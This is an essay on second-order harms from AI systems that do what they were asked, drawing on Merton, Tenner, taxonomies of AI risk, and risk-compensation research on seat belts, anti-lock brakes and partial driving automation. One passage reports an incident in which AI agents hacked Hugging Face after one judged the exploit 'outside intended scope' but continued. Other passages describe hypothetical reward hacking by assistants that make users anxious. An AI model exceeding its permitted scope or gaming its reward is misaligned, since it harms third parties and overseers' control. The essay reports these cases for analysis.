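# Second-order harms from AI systems that do exactly what they were asked

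## What second-order harm is and what kinds there are

Second-order harm occurs when an AI system does what its makers and users asked, but the people, institutions and other machines around it respond in ways that leave people worse off. For example, in 2016 Chicago's police department introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, according to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann summarises in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Officers set out for 911 calls more slowly, arrived later, and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen even when the system worked correctly, because an officer who is checking an alert cannot answer a call for help. If dispatchers had ignored the alerts, callers would have waited no longer than before.

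Three conditions distinguish these harms from more familiar ones. The system did what it was asked to do, it deceived nobody, and its user meant no harm. The first condition excludes malfunctions, the second excludes models that hide their conduct from the people who oversee them, and the third excludes fraud and cyberattacks.

That last condition applies only to the user, and the people who respond may be malicious. In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview in Invention & Technology, the historian of technology Edward Tenner gave the example of car alarms. Once enough cars have them, a thief who can no longer hot-wire a parked car may get a pistol and take a car from its driver. The alarm worked, and the owner who fitted it did nothing wrong.

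The Chicago case easily meets the conditions about deception and purpose, but it may not fully meet the one about the specification. Hoffmann counts ShotSpotter among the systems that functioned as intended, but does not separate dispatches to real gunfire from dispatches to other loud noises, which are ordinary errors that cause ordinary harm.

### Fixing the specification in advance

Whether a harm counts as misalignment can depend on whether the specification is fixed before or after the harm occurs. (Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, or according to stated values.) Afterward, someone can always point out that nobody in Chicago wanted slower 911 responses and conclude that the system was misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to this reasoning. An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader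 goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. Anyone free to choose among these after the event can describe almost any bad result as unintended. "Misaligned" then means only that things went badly, which gives an engineer no property to test for.

The remedy is to set the target before the system acts and judge the system only against that target. Courts similarly judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. That system did well by the intentions and knowledge of 2000. If Transformers later did severe damage to society, someone who judges by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. They would also have no principled date at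 which to stop counting outcomes.

Under the same rule, some systems count as misaligned whether or not they cause damage. In 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but carried on because the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing it. According to Großmann, METR called this a misalignment incident. It would have been one even if the break-in had hurt nobody, so it falls outside the subject of second-order harm.

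Second-order harms are harder to distinguish from the harms of misspecified goals. A goal is misspecified when it fails to capture what its author wanted at the time of writing. For example, a developer might want a helpful assistant but train it to maximise the number of suggestions that users accept. If the model learns that anxious users accept more, and so makes them anxious, it is exploiting the difference between what the developer wanted and what they specified. Researchers call this reward hacking. The harm comes from the system's own behaviour, and users need not do anything new for it to occur. The Chicago police, by contrast, wanted a device that reports gunfire, and that is what they asked for.

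The question here is what ShotSpotter was meant to do on the day it went live. A better specification might have required it to account for officers' time, but somebody would have had to foresee the harm or learn from it to write one.

Under this rule, a developer with a narrow specification passes easily. If a detector only has to detect gunfire, for example, few harms count as its failures. Meeting the specification therefore doesn't show whether the developer is to blame. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, suggests using the legal scale: intent, oblique intent (a side effect the actor knew about), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the actor should have known about) and accident. A second-order harm can fall anywhere below intent on this scale, and many were foreseeable, including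 some that developers did foresee.

### Merton's sources and Tenner's revenge effects

Social scientists studied this problem long before AI existed. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which gives five reasons why deliberate action has results that the actor did not foresee. The first is ignorance, sometimes of things that nobody could have known. The second is error, typically the assumption that what worked last time will work again. The third is wanting the immediate result so much that people do not look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". The fourth is acting on basic values regardless of the consequences. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, was the Protestant ethic, which encouraged hard work and thrift and so produced wealth that weakened its asceticism. The fifth is public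 prediction, because people hear the prediction and act on it. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer, and his prediction helped to spread organised labour, which slowed that process.

Four of these concern the limits of the person who acts. Only public prediction depends on how other people respond, and the same effect occurs when an AI system's forecasts change the thing they forecast. Merton added two cautions that still hold. Unforeseen consequences need not be bad, and the purposes people declare afterwards are poor evidence of what they intended. His example was a rider who was thrown from his horse and said that he was simply dismounting.

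Merton promised a monograph on unintended consequences but never delivered it. Tenner (2025), in *A World of Unintended Consequences*, guesses that it might have become a book about everything. Tenner's own *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) is narrower. It covers what Tenner calls revenge effects, which are consequences of a technology that undo its benefit or create a new problem.

He distinguishes revenge effects from side effects, trade-offs and breakdowns. Baldness from chemotherapy is a side effect, but a second, equally lethal cancer caused by the treatment is a revenge effect, an example quoted in Merrill's (1999) review of the book, also titled *Why Things Bite Back*. Safety rules that raise air fares are a trade-off. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* describes how such a rule could have a revenge effect. If every infant needed a separate, paid seat, and many families decided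 to drive instead, more children could die on the roads than the rule saved in the air. Trefil, a physicist who reviewed the book in 1997, wrote that a flat tyre is bad luck, but that it is a revenge effect when everyone drives because cars are convenient and the roads clog until nobody moves.

Tenner sorts revenge effects into five types. In a repeating effect, a faster tool leads people to do the job more often. Better household appliances raised standards of cleanliness, so people spent at least as long on housework as before. In a recomplicating effect, a technology brings complications that cancel its benefits. Touch-tone telephones were quicker than rotary ones until voicemail menus and extra dialling codes gave people more to dial. Recongesting effects, which some summaries such as Farnam Street's omit, occur when new capacity fills up, as it does on ring roads and the radio spectrum.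 In a rearranging effect, the problem moves elsewhere, as when air conditioning cools an underground train but heats the platform. A regenerating effect multiplies the original problem, as when pesticides leave behind the pests that can survive them. Tenner also gives an example from the Gulf War, when Tel Aviv may have suffered more damage after Patriot missiles arrived to shoot down Scuds, even though fewer Scuds came, because the interceptions caused debris to fall.

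One of Tenner's cases closely resembles Chicago. In Philadelphia in the early 1990s, automatic security systems made 157,000 calls to the police over three years, of which only 3,000, about 2%, were real. The false calls took up the equivalent of 58 full-time officers. Owners of the alarms were safer, but Tenner suggested that the diversion of police may have promoted crime elsewhere, though he had no measurement of this. The Chicago evaluation is stronger evidence because it measured what happened to everyone else's calls. The Philadelphia alarms are also a much weaker example of a device meeting its specification, since about 98% of their calls were false.

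### Can the idea be tested?

A critic can fairly suspect that "second-order harm" will fit any outcome, since every new technology is followed by some changes for the worse. Reviewers raised versions of this objection against Tenner, and the sharpest is in the London Review of Books review of *Why Things Bite Back*. The reviewer grants that the mechanism is plain for pests, because beetles that survive spraying have the field to themselves and so spraying selects for resistance. But no part of a telephone network gains by working against its owners, and Tenner offers no general mechanism that covers both cases. Worse, whether something counts as a revenge effect or a side effect depends on how the intention is described. For example, better equipment and sports medicine have made some sports duller to watch, which is a revenge effect if the innovations were meant to make sport more interesting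 and a side effect otherwise.

Trefil's complaint was milder. He asked, if the thesis is that solving one problem turns up others, "What else is new?" In a letter in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997), Eugene Rosa, a professor of environmental policy, objected that people are just as bad at predicting pleasant surprises, and that a theory of surprises should cover both kinds. Tenner accepted that his book leaned towards the negative. He said he had also thought of writing about social consequences, until that too "began to look like a book about everything". Nearly thirty years later, he says the subject suits case studies better than grand theory. He also repeats the economist Albert Hirschman's warning that people who dwell on the unintended consequences of an opponent's policies invite the same criticism of their own.

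The objection about intentions is right about Tenner, and fixing the specification in advance answers a good part of it, since nobody then gets to choose the intention to suit the result. The lack of a general mechanism matters less if one stops looking for a general mechanism. A claim of second-order harm becomes testable when it names who responded, what they responded to, and what would have happened otherwise. The Chicago claim does this. If dispatches had doubled and 911 response times had held steady, it would have been false. (A bare comparison of before and after would still not be enough, because a pandemic also fell in those six years. One would want to compare police districts that had the detector with districts that did not yet have it.)

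Let B be the benefit that a system would bring if everyone went on behaving as before, and let R be what people lose because their behavior changes. The net benefit is B − R. There is second-order harm whenever R is greater than zero, but the system has backfired only if R exceeds B, which takes much more evidence to show. Accounts of Tenner's revenge effects blur the two. Merrill describes the effects as partly cancelling the benefit, while Farnam Street says they must reverse it for at least some users. R can also be negative, when people respond in ways that add to the benefit, which addresses Rosa's point. Hirschman thought this happened often in development projects, where unforeseen difficulties prompted unforeseen ingenuity.

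B and R may also affect different people. In Philadelphia, the alarm owners got B, while R, if Tenner was right, fell on people who needed a police officer. Adding B and R in such cases involves a moral judgement as well as arithmetic.

The definition leaves out things that many people would call harm from technology. Lears, in *The Gremlin in the Machine*, points to office workers who lost their jobs to computers in the corporate downsizing of the 1990s. The computers cut costs, as their buyers intended, so by Tenner's definition there was no revenge effect. If the employers' purpose was to shed staff, the job losses were intended too, so they were not second-order harm either.

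### What existing classifications of AI risk allow for

Writers on AI risk long divided it into misuse, where somebody uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out the harm a technology can do when nobody misuses it and it behaves "just as intended". Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this pushed governments that thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but this kind of harm is possible even if they mattered little.

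Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk. Their test is whether changing the behaviour of any one person or firm would change the level of risk. If the level would hardly move, the cause lies in the incentives that everyone faces. Similarly, the steepness of a slope may explain an avalanche better than the skier who set it off. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping some missiles that would survive a first strike. Better data collection and processing could let one state find the other's hidden missiles. The state with the exposed missiles would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, which might lead to a war in which no AI system fires a weapon.

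Most second-order harm is structural in this sense. But not all structural harm is second-order, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe also use the word for pressures on the people who build AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The incentives were structural, but the harm was first-order because the car itself was unsafe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* reasonably concludes that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This perspective is useful for finding causes, but it can't serve as a list of mechanisms because it applies to every risk.

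*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, aims for a complete list. It sorts harms by accountability, asking in turn whether one identifiable group built the technology, whether that group expected a major impact, whether it expected serious risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was a state. The category "worse than expected" covers technology whose makers wrongly expected a large impact without substantial risk. Its two example stories fit second-order harm badly, although the definition seems to cover it. In one, an email assistant learns from users' acceptance of its drafts, finds that nervous users accept more, and slowly makes a large part of the population distrustful. In the other, software that mediates between governments learns to maximise engagement and leaves them with treaties that only the software can manage. Both stories are about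 misspecified goals, because each system pursued a poor proxy for what its makers wanted.

Critch and Russell give better examples under another label, "bigger than expected". A chatbot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, and the person has a pleasant walk. When a million copies persuade a million people, the park becomes unbearable, even though each copy's advice was good on its own. Critch and Russell also tell a longer story about a chatbot for people under stress, which does well in a six-month trial and then spreads until more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The trial did not recruit whole groups of friends. After the chatbot spreads, friends hear the same suggestion to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, find that the others are considering it too, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The story is fiction, but testing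 systems on one user at a time really can miss harmful responses that arise only among users who know each other.

Hoffmann, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived six mechanisms of harm from a close study of over 200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that held more than 1,200 when Hoffmann wrote. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a fresh random sample of 200 reports. Three mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which arises when a system that works as intended is used in a setting it does not suit. AI failures were the most common, with 89 of the 200 sampled reports.

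Of the concepts in the AI literature that come with cases, integration harm is the closest to second-order harm, and ShotSpotter is one of its cases. But integration harm is broader than second-order harm. Hoffmann also includes the software Starbucks used to set shifts by predicted customer traffic, which left staff with erratic hours at short notice. The schedule caused that harm directly, without anyone having to respond to it.

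Incident counts are a poor measure of second-order harm, so the 89 failures do not show that it is rare. The database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents striking incidents and probably under-represents integration harm. It includes almost no gradual harm, such as Hoffmann's example of pupils who rely too heavily on AI. CSET's framework also requires a direct link between what the system did and the harm, but second-order harm happens through other people's decisions. Most of the usable evidence comes from experiments and field studies.

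### Five mechanisms and a special case

Tenner sorts harms by the shape of the outcome, Critch and Russell sort them by who is accountable, and Hoffmann sorts them by what went wrong. A researcher testing for second-order harm needs to know whose behaviour to watch, so it makes more sense to sort by who or what responds and what they respond to.

| Mechanism | Who or what responds | To what | Where the harm appears |
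|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Users and developers | Being better protected, or feeling so | In the extra risks they take |
| Loss of skill | People who hand a task to a system | No longer having to do the task | When the system is absent or wrong |
| Volume effect | Users, and then whoever must deal with what they produce | A steep fall in the cost of an action | In institutions built for a smaller load |
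| Feedback | People who act on a system's output, and then the system itself | A prediction or a recommendation | In the world from which the system takes its next input |
| Interaction effect | Other AI systems | One another's outputs | In a joint result that nobody asked for |

Risk compensation has been studied the longest of these, with Sam Peltzman's and Gerald Wilde's work on drivers central to the research. It also helped inspire Tenner's book, as he had noticed that early buyers of antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers who used them to drive faster. Those drivers sped up while the brakes were working, whereas the harm from loss of skill stays hidden until someone needs the skill.

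The Chicago case is a volume effect. An alert takes almost no effort to produce, so there were many, but a police force has a fixed number of officers on a given night. Volume effects include both Tenner's repeating effect, where people do more of something, and his recongesting effect, where something fills up as a result.

Critch and Russell illustrate feedback with a public algorithm that employers use to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants, unable to find work, steal. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, arrests go up, and the new arrest data reinforces the algorithm's predictions. Interaction effects require at least two systems. One afternoon in 2010, trading algorithms from many firms reacted to one another and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, though no firm had asked its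 algorithm to cause a crash.

Correlated failure, where many users fail at once because they rely on the same model or similar ones, is a less clear case of second-order harm. The models need not react to each other, and the error that triggers the failure may be an ordinary malfunction. The second-order part is that users all chose the same good product, which turns what would have been scattered small mistakes into one large one.

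The table is incomplete. For example, no row covers a state that escalates early out of fear of a rival whose sensors can now find its missiles. The rows can overlap, since people who use a tool more because it is cheap may also lose the skill it replaces.

The special case is defined by what somebody deploys, whichever mechanism follows. When the system is itself a treatment or a safeguard, its harms are iatrogenic, a medical term for damage done by the cure that the social critic Ivan Illich applied well beyond medicine. Safeguards differ from other systems in two ways. First, their whole benefit is harm avoided, so a bad enough response can leave people with more of the harm they wanted to reduce, as with the infants in Tenner's airline example. Second, safeguards provoke the people they watch or obstruct, who may react in a way that none of the five mechanisms describes, as the car thief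 with the pistol did. A less violent example is NarxCare, an algorithm that gives American patients a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. Many states require doctors to consult the system before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can read the data without a warrant. Hoffmann classes the case as a failure of human oversight, because doctors who fear for their licences defer to the score. But even if every score were accurate, doctors who knew that the police might be reading would still prescribe less than they think right, and patients with chronic pain would still go without. This harm comes from the doctors' caution, so it isn't risk compensation, which would have made them careless.

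## Risk compensation: do protected people take more risks?

People take risks because they get something in return. A driver who speeds gets home sooner, but fear of a crash helps keep the speed down. Good brakes make a crash less likely, and a seat belt makes it less severe. With either, driving a little faster adds less danger than before but saves just as much time, so some drivers will speed up. Hedlund, who reviewed the evidence in a lecture to an injury-prevention conference in 2000, describes this as the hypothesis that people "use up" their added safety.

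Drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt aren't necessarily making a mistake. They may prefer to save time even if they end up as likely to die as they were without the belt. But their speed also endangers pedestrians, who don't save any time.

### How much of the gain is lost

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans put the possible outcomes into one formula, in a book chapter available as Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

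actual safety gain = (1 + f) × expected safety gain

The expected gain is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour, and f describes how people respond. If f is 0, their response doesn't affect the gain. Between 0 and −1 they lose part of the gain, at −1 they lose all of it, and below −1 they end up less safe than they started. If f is above 0, they have become more careful. If B is again the expected benefit and R is what people lose by changing their behaviour, then R = −f × B. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation for the response and excludes people who become more cautious.

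Suppose 100 drivers and 20 pedestrians die each year on a region's roads. A new device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20% but doesn't protect pedestrians. If drivers then take more risks and crashes of every kind increase by 10%, driver deaths fall to 88 (100 × 0.8 × 1.1) and pedestrian deaths rise to 22 (20 × 1.1).

| | Before the device | Device, same driving | Device, 10% more crashes | Device, 20% more crashes |
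|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver deaths | 100 | 80 | 88 | 96 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

With 10% more crashes, the device saves 10 lives a year instead of 20, so f is −0.5. With 20% more crashes, it saves no lives on balance, so f is −1. In that second case, four fewer drivers and four more pedestrians die each year, a change that an official looking only at total deaths would miss.

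### Peltzman's offset and Wilde's thermostat

Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that American car safety rules had led drivers to take more risks. In the mid to late 1960s the federal government required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20% higher without these features. Peltzman, an economist, compared the trend in deaths with economic and other variables and concluded that the rules had prevented almost no deaths overall. They had saved the lives of some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and there were more non-fatal accidents. His most confident finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that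 "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

That claim is about deaths. Peltzman was more guarded about drivers' behaviour, finding only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. He attributed only part of the shortfall to drivers. Some people would have bought safer cars without any law, so engineers overestimated the gain when they credited every belt and padded panel to regulation.

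Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths inside cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. These re-analyses gave more support to the idea that drivers respond to protection than to the idea that their response cancels its benefits.

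In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the much stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on a single factor, its target level of risk. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. Wilde's *Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares this to a thermostat. A slow heating system or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing, but only a new setting changes the average. Wilde also imagines a cigarette half as deadly as today's. In this scenario, smokers smoke twice as many, fewer quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then cut back on other unhealthy habits, and total deaths from the way they live stay about the same.

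For Peltzman, protection changes how much people expect to lose by taking risks, and f could in principle take any value. Wilde's theory requires f to settle at −1 for every measure that does not change people's target level of risk. It implies that engineering cannot make people safer in the long run, and that governments and employers should instead try to increase people's desire to be safe, for instance by rewarding accident-free work. Wilde's entry supports this with a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace accident prevention, in which incentives generally did better than engineering improvements. But the theory requires engineering to have no long-run benefit, and incentives could do better even if engineering also helped.

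Wilde's theory is also hard to refute. It predicts accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, so a fall in accidents per kilometre does not count against it if people travel more. Wilde notes that accidents per kilometre fell a great deal over the twentieth century, while accidents per head showed no downward trend after he allowed for periods of high unemployment. But even if accidents per head did fall, a defender could say that people's target level of risk had fallen too. Unless somebody measures that target separately, any accident record will fit the theory. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless debate another version of the problem: whether making one stretch of road safer leads to more accidents on another.

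### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if more belt use changes the number of pedestrians killed, people must be driving differently. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used this to test Peltzman's idea on data from the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them passed seat-belt laws in that period, in different years, and roadside surveys recorded how many people wore belts.

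Simply comparing belt use with deaths across states and years is badly misleading. In such a comparison, 10% more belt use went with about 1.6% more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which looks like compensation, but also with about 1.1% more deaths inside cars, and nobody thinks belts kill the people who wear them. More likely, people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Garbacz, who had found very little offsetting in 1985, came to accept it in the early 1990s because of results like these.

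Cohen and Einav dealt with this problem by following each state over time and using only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. With this method, a 10% increase in belt use was associated with 1.3% fewer deaths inside cars and no significant change in deaths outside them. This rules out the possibility that riskier driving fully offset the belts' benefit to the people wearing them, but it is weaker evidence against a partial offset. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside, so the estimate for people outside cars is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 2.8% fewer deaths to 2% more. If crashes of every kind had risen by 2%, riskier driving would have cancelled around 60% of the belts' direct benefit.

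Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. The shortfall need not mean that belted drivers took more risks. Cautious people are more likely to obey a seat-belt law and have fewer crashes, so a law that mainly recruits them saves fewer lives than laboratory tests suggest, even if nobody drives any faster. Evans allowed for this and found that the fall in deaths closely matched what engineers should have expected. He put f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, and thought it slightly more likely that belts made drivers more careful than less, perhaps because buckling up reminds them that they could crash.

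Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the state comparison and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Deaths outside cars generally did not clearly rise, but when they gave populous states more weight, a switch to this stricter enforcement was associated with significantly more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

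Their year-by-year figures don't fit well with Wilde's theory that feedback wears such gains away. In one version, deaths inside cars were 5.1% lower in the year a strict law took effect and 8.6% lower four or more years later. These are deaths per mile, so the theory could still be right if belt laws had led people to drive about 9% further, but an increase that large seems unlikely. Some evidence from individual drivers does support Wilde. In an experiment by Janssen (1994), people who did not normally wear belts drove faster and followed other cars more closely when they had to wear one. If drivers in general do this, the effect on deaths is too small to detect reliably in the state data.

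### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner. One analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. This is hard to check by comparing cars with and without the brakes because, as Tenner had noticed, many early buyers already liked to take risks. Researchers in Munich therefore assigned taxi drivers at random to taxis with or without the brakes. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they were testing Wilde's prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986.

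Drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents overall as drivers without them. They had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, and seemed to take less care on snow and ice than the brakes justified. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Wilde's entry cites the Munich results as support for risk homeostasis. Evans sees only a partial offset, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. Both readings fit the data, since f is about −1 when measured by crashes and between −1 and 0 when measured by harm. Harm is the better measure because few people would consider a minor collision as bad as a serious injury.

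American crash records at first seemed to show something similar. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) tested whether drivers with anti-lock brakes were going faster, in a study for the US road safety agency (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*). They measured cars' speeds from bridges over four divided highways in Ohio and filmed nearly 10,000 number plates, most of which they could trace to find out what brakes the car had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

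Mazzae and colleagues conclude that drivers on real roads do not adapt to anti-lock brakes, but their data do not support so broad a conclusion. They measured only speed, in daylight, on main roads, and drivers can also compensate by following more closely or paying less attention, as some did in Munich. Crash records are better evidence against compensation. By 2000, an analysis of more recent cars had found that the brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes, leaving much less for bolder driving to explain.

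### Larger offsets, and some backfires

In some settings, drivers clearly respond to added protection by taking more risk. Evans and Herman (1976) sat people in a stationary car on a private road and recorded the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming vehicle. When the experimenters let the car accelerate harder, drivers gained an extra half-second of safety margin but accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the gain. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them but were still less likely to skid.

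In a Finnish experiment cited in Wilde's entry, changes in driving came closer to cancelling the whole safety benefit. Road engineers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly selected road and left another 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster after dark on the roads with posts, and accidents per kilometre driven on those roads did not fall and, if anything, rose.

Some of the clearest evidence of compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, and Pope and Tollison (2010) found compensation after a 2001 rule required drivers to wear head and neck restraints. Racing drivers win by going slightly faster than the others, know exactly what equipment is in their cars, and spend hours driving at the limit of what those cars can do. Commuters differ on all these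 points, so the NASCAR studies show that compensation can be strong but are little help in estimating its size on ordinary roads.

Painting a pedestrian crossing can increase the risk to the people who use it. Over five years, Herms (1972) counted 177 pedestrians hit on 400 painted crossings, 18 of whom died, compared with 31 hit and 3 killed on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but pedestrians on them were still about twice as likely to be hit. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while drivers took no more care than before. Herms did not choose at random which crossings to paint, so their locations could explain some of the difference.

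The evidence that helmets backfire is much weaker. When one Nigerian state made motorcyclists wear them, deaths rose from 5 in the two years before to 18 in the two years after, a 171% increase after allowing for growth in registered motorcycles. But these numbers are very small, and officials may have become better at recording casualties. Evans marked the result as doubtful because it conflicts with studies of helmet laws that had far more data.

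### When to expect compensation

In the studies above, compensation is often partial, sometimes absent and rarely complete. Research on which measures provoke it came late, and *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) still described knowledge of the subject as limited. The studies nevertheless suggest some conditions under which it occurs.

People compensate for a protection only if they notice it. Few drivers know that their doors contain steel beams to protect them in a side impact, so Evans puts f for these beams very close to zero. In a US telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In a test-track experiment that Mazzae and colleagues describe, drivers who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised emergency stops drove faster than those with ordinary brakes. Drivers who had only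 heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster.

People respond to the protection they think they have, which may be more or less than they actually have. When Sweden and Iceland switched to driving on the right, people expected many serious accidents. Drivers took more care and serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their old trend once people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The pedestrians on painted crossings seem to have made the opposite mistake, believing they were safer than they were. Measures that look more protective than they are are the most likely to backfire.

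People notice both seat belts and better brakes, but belts produce less compensation, so noticing a protection isn't enough. People must also have something to gain from taking more risk, and fear must have been holding them back. A taxi driver earns more by finishing trips sooner. A driver stuck in traffic gains nothing from better brakes until the road clears, and one who was already driving as fast as she liked has no reason to speed up. Belts may also affect the decision less because they prevent only some of the consequences of a crash. A belted driver could still wreck the car, end up in court or kill someone, whereas better brakes reduce the chance of all three.

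Risk compensation also requires some way to take more risk. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that experiments disagree partly because some give people no way to return the risk to its old level. When they provided one in a driving simulator, people overcompensated on certain behaviours. Because nobody can die in a simulator, the result may exaggerate how boldly people would drive on a road.

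Whether the harm falls on other people depends on what the protection does. A belt or an airbag protects only the people inside the car in a crash, so any increase in risky driving leaves everyone outside worse off. Brakes that prevent crashes also protect pedestrians, and some of that benefit can remain even if drivers take more risks. If the device in the worked example had prevented a fifth of all crashes, instead of a fifth of driver deaths, and bolder driving had then raised crashes by 10% from that lower level, 17.6 pedestrians would have died each year, compared with 20 before anyone fitted the device.

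## Safer AI and riskier use by users and developers

Better brakes let a driver go faster. Software that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead also lets the driver look away from the road, so drivers can offset its safety benefit by paying less attention as well as by driving faster. These partial automation systems still need a person to watch the road and take over when the software can't handle a situation. Researchers use the term automation complacency for when people watch a reliable machine less closely than they need to.

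Complacency can be risk compensation or simple inattention. A driver who answers a message because they think the car can manage the next ten seconds is compensating, since they accept more risk in return for a benefit. A driver whose mind wanders after an uneventful hour gains nothing and hasn't decided to take a risk. A heavy fine might deter the first driver, but the second needs an alarm to bring their attention back to the road.

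### Attention under partial automation

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 Boston-area commuters a Volvo for four weeks and filmed them on motorways. The car had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

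| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in the two earlier groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but within a month their distraction had more than tripled. Drivers in the last group were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits.

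These percentages come from very little driving. The middle group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, and roughly nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities account for nearly all of its 24.7%. The early caution is consistent with an on-road experiment in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, where partial automation increased drivers' workload, which may mean they were paying more attention.

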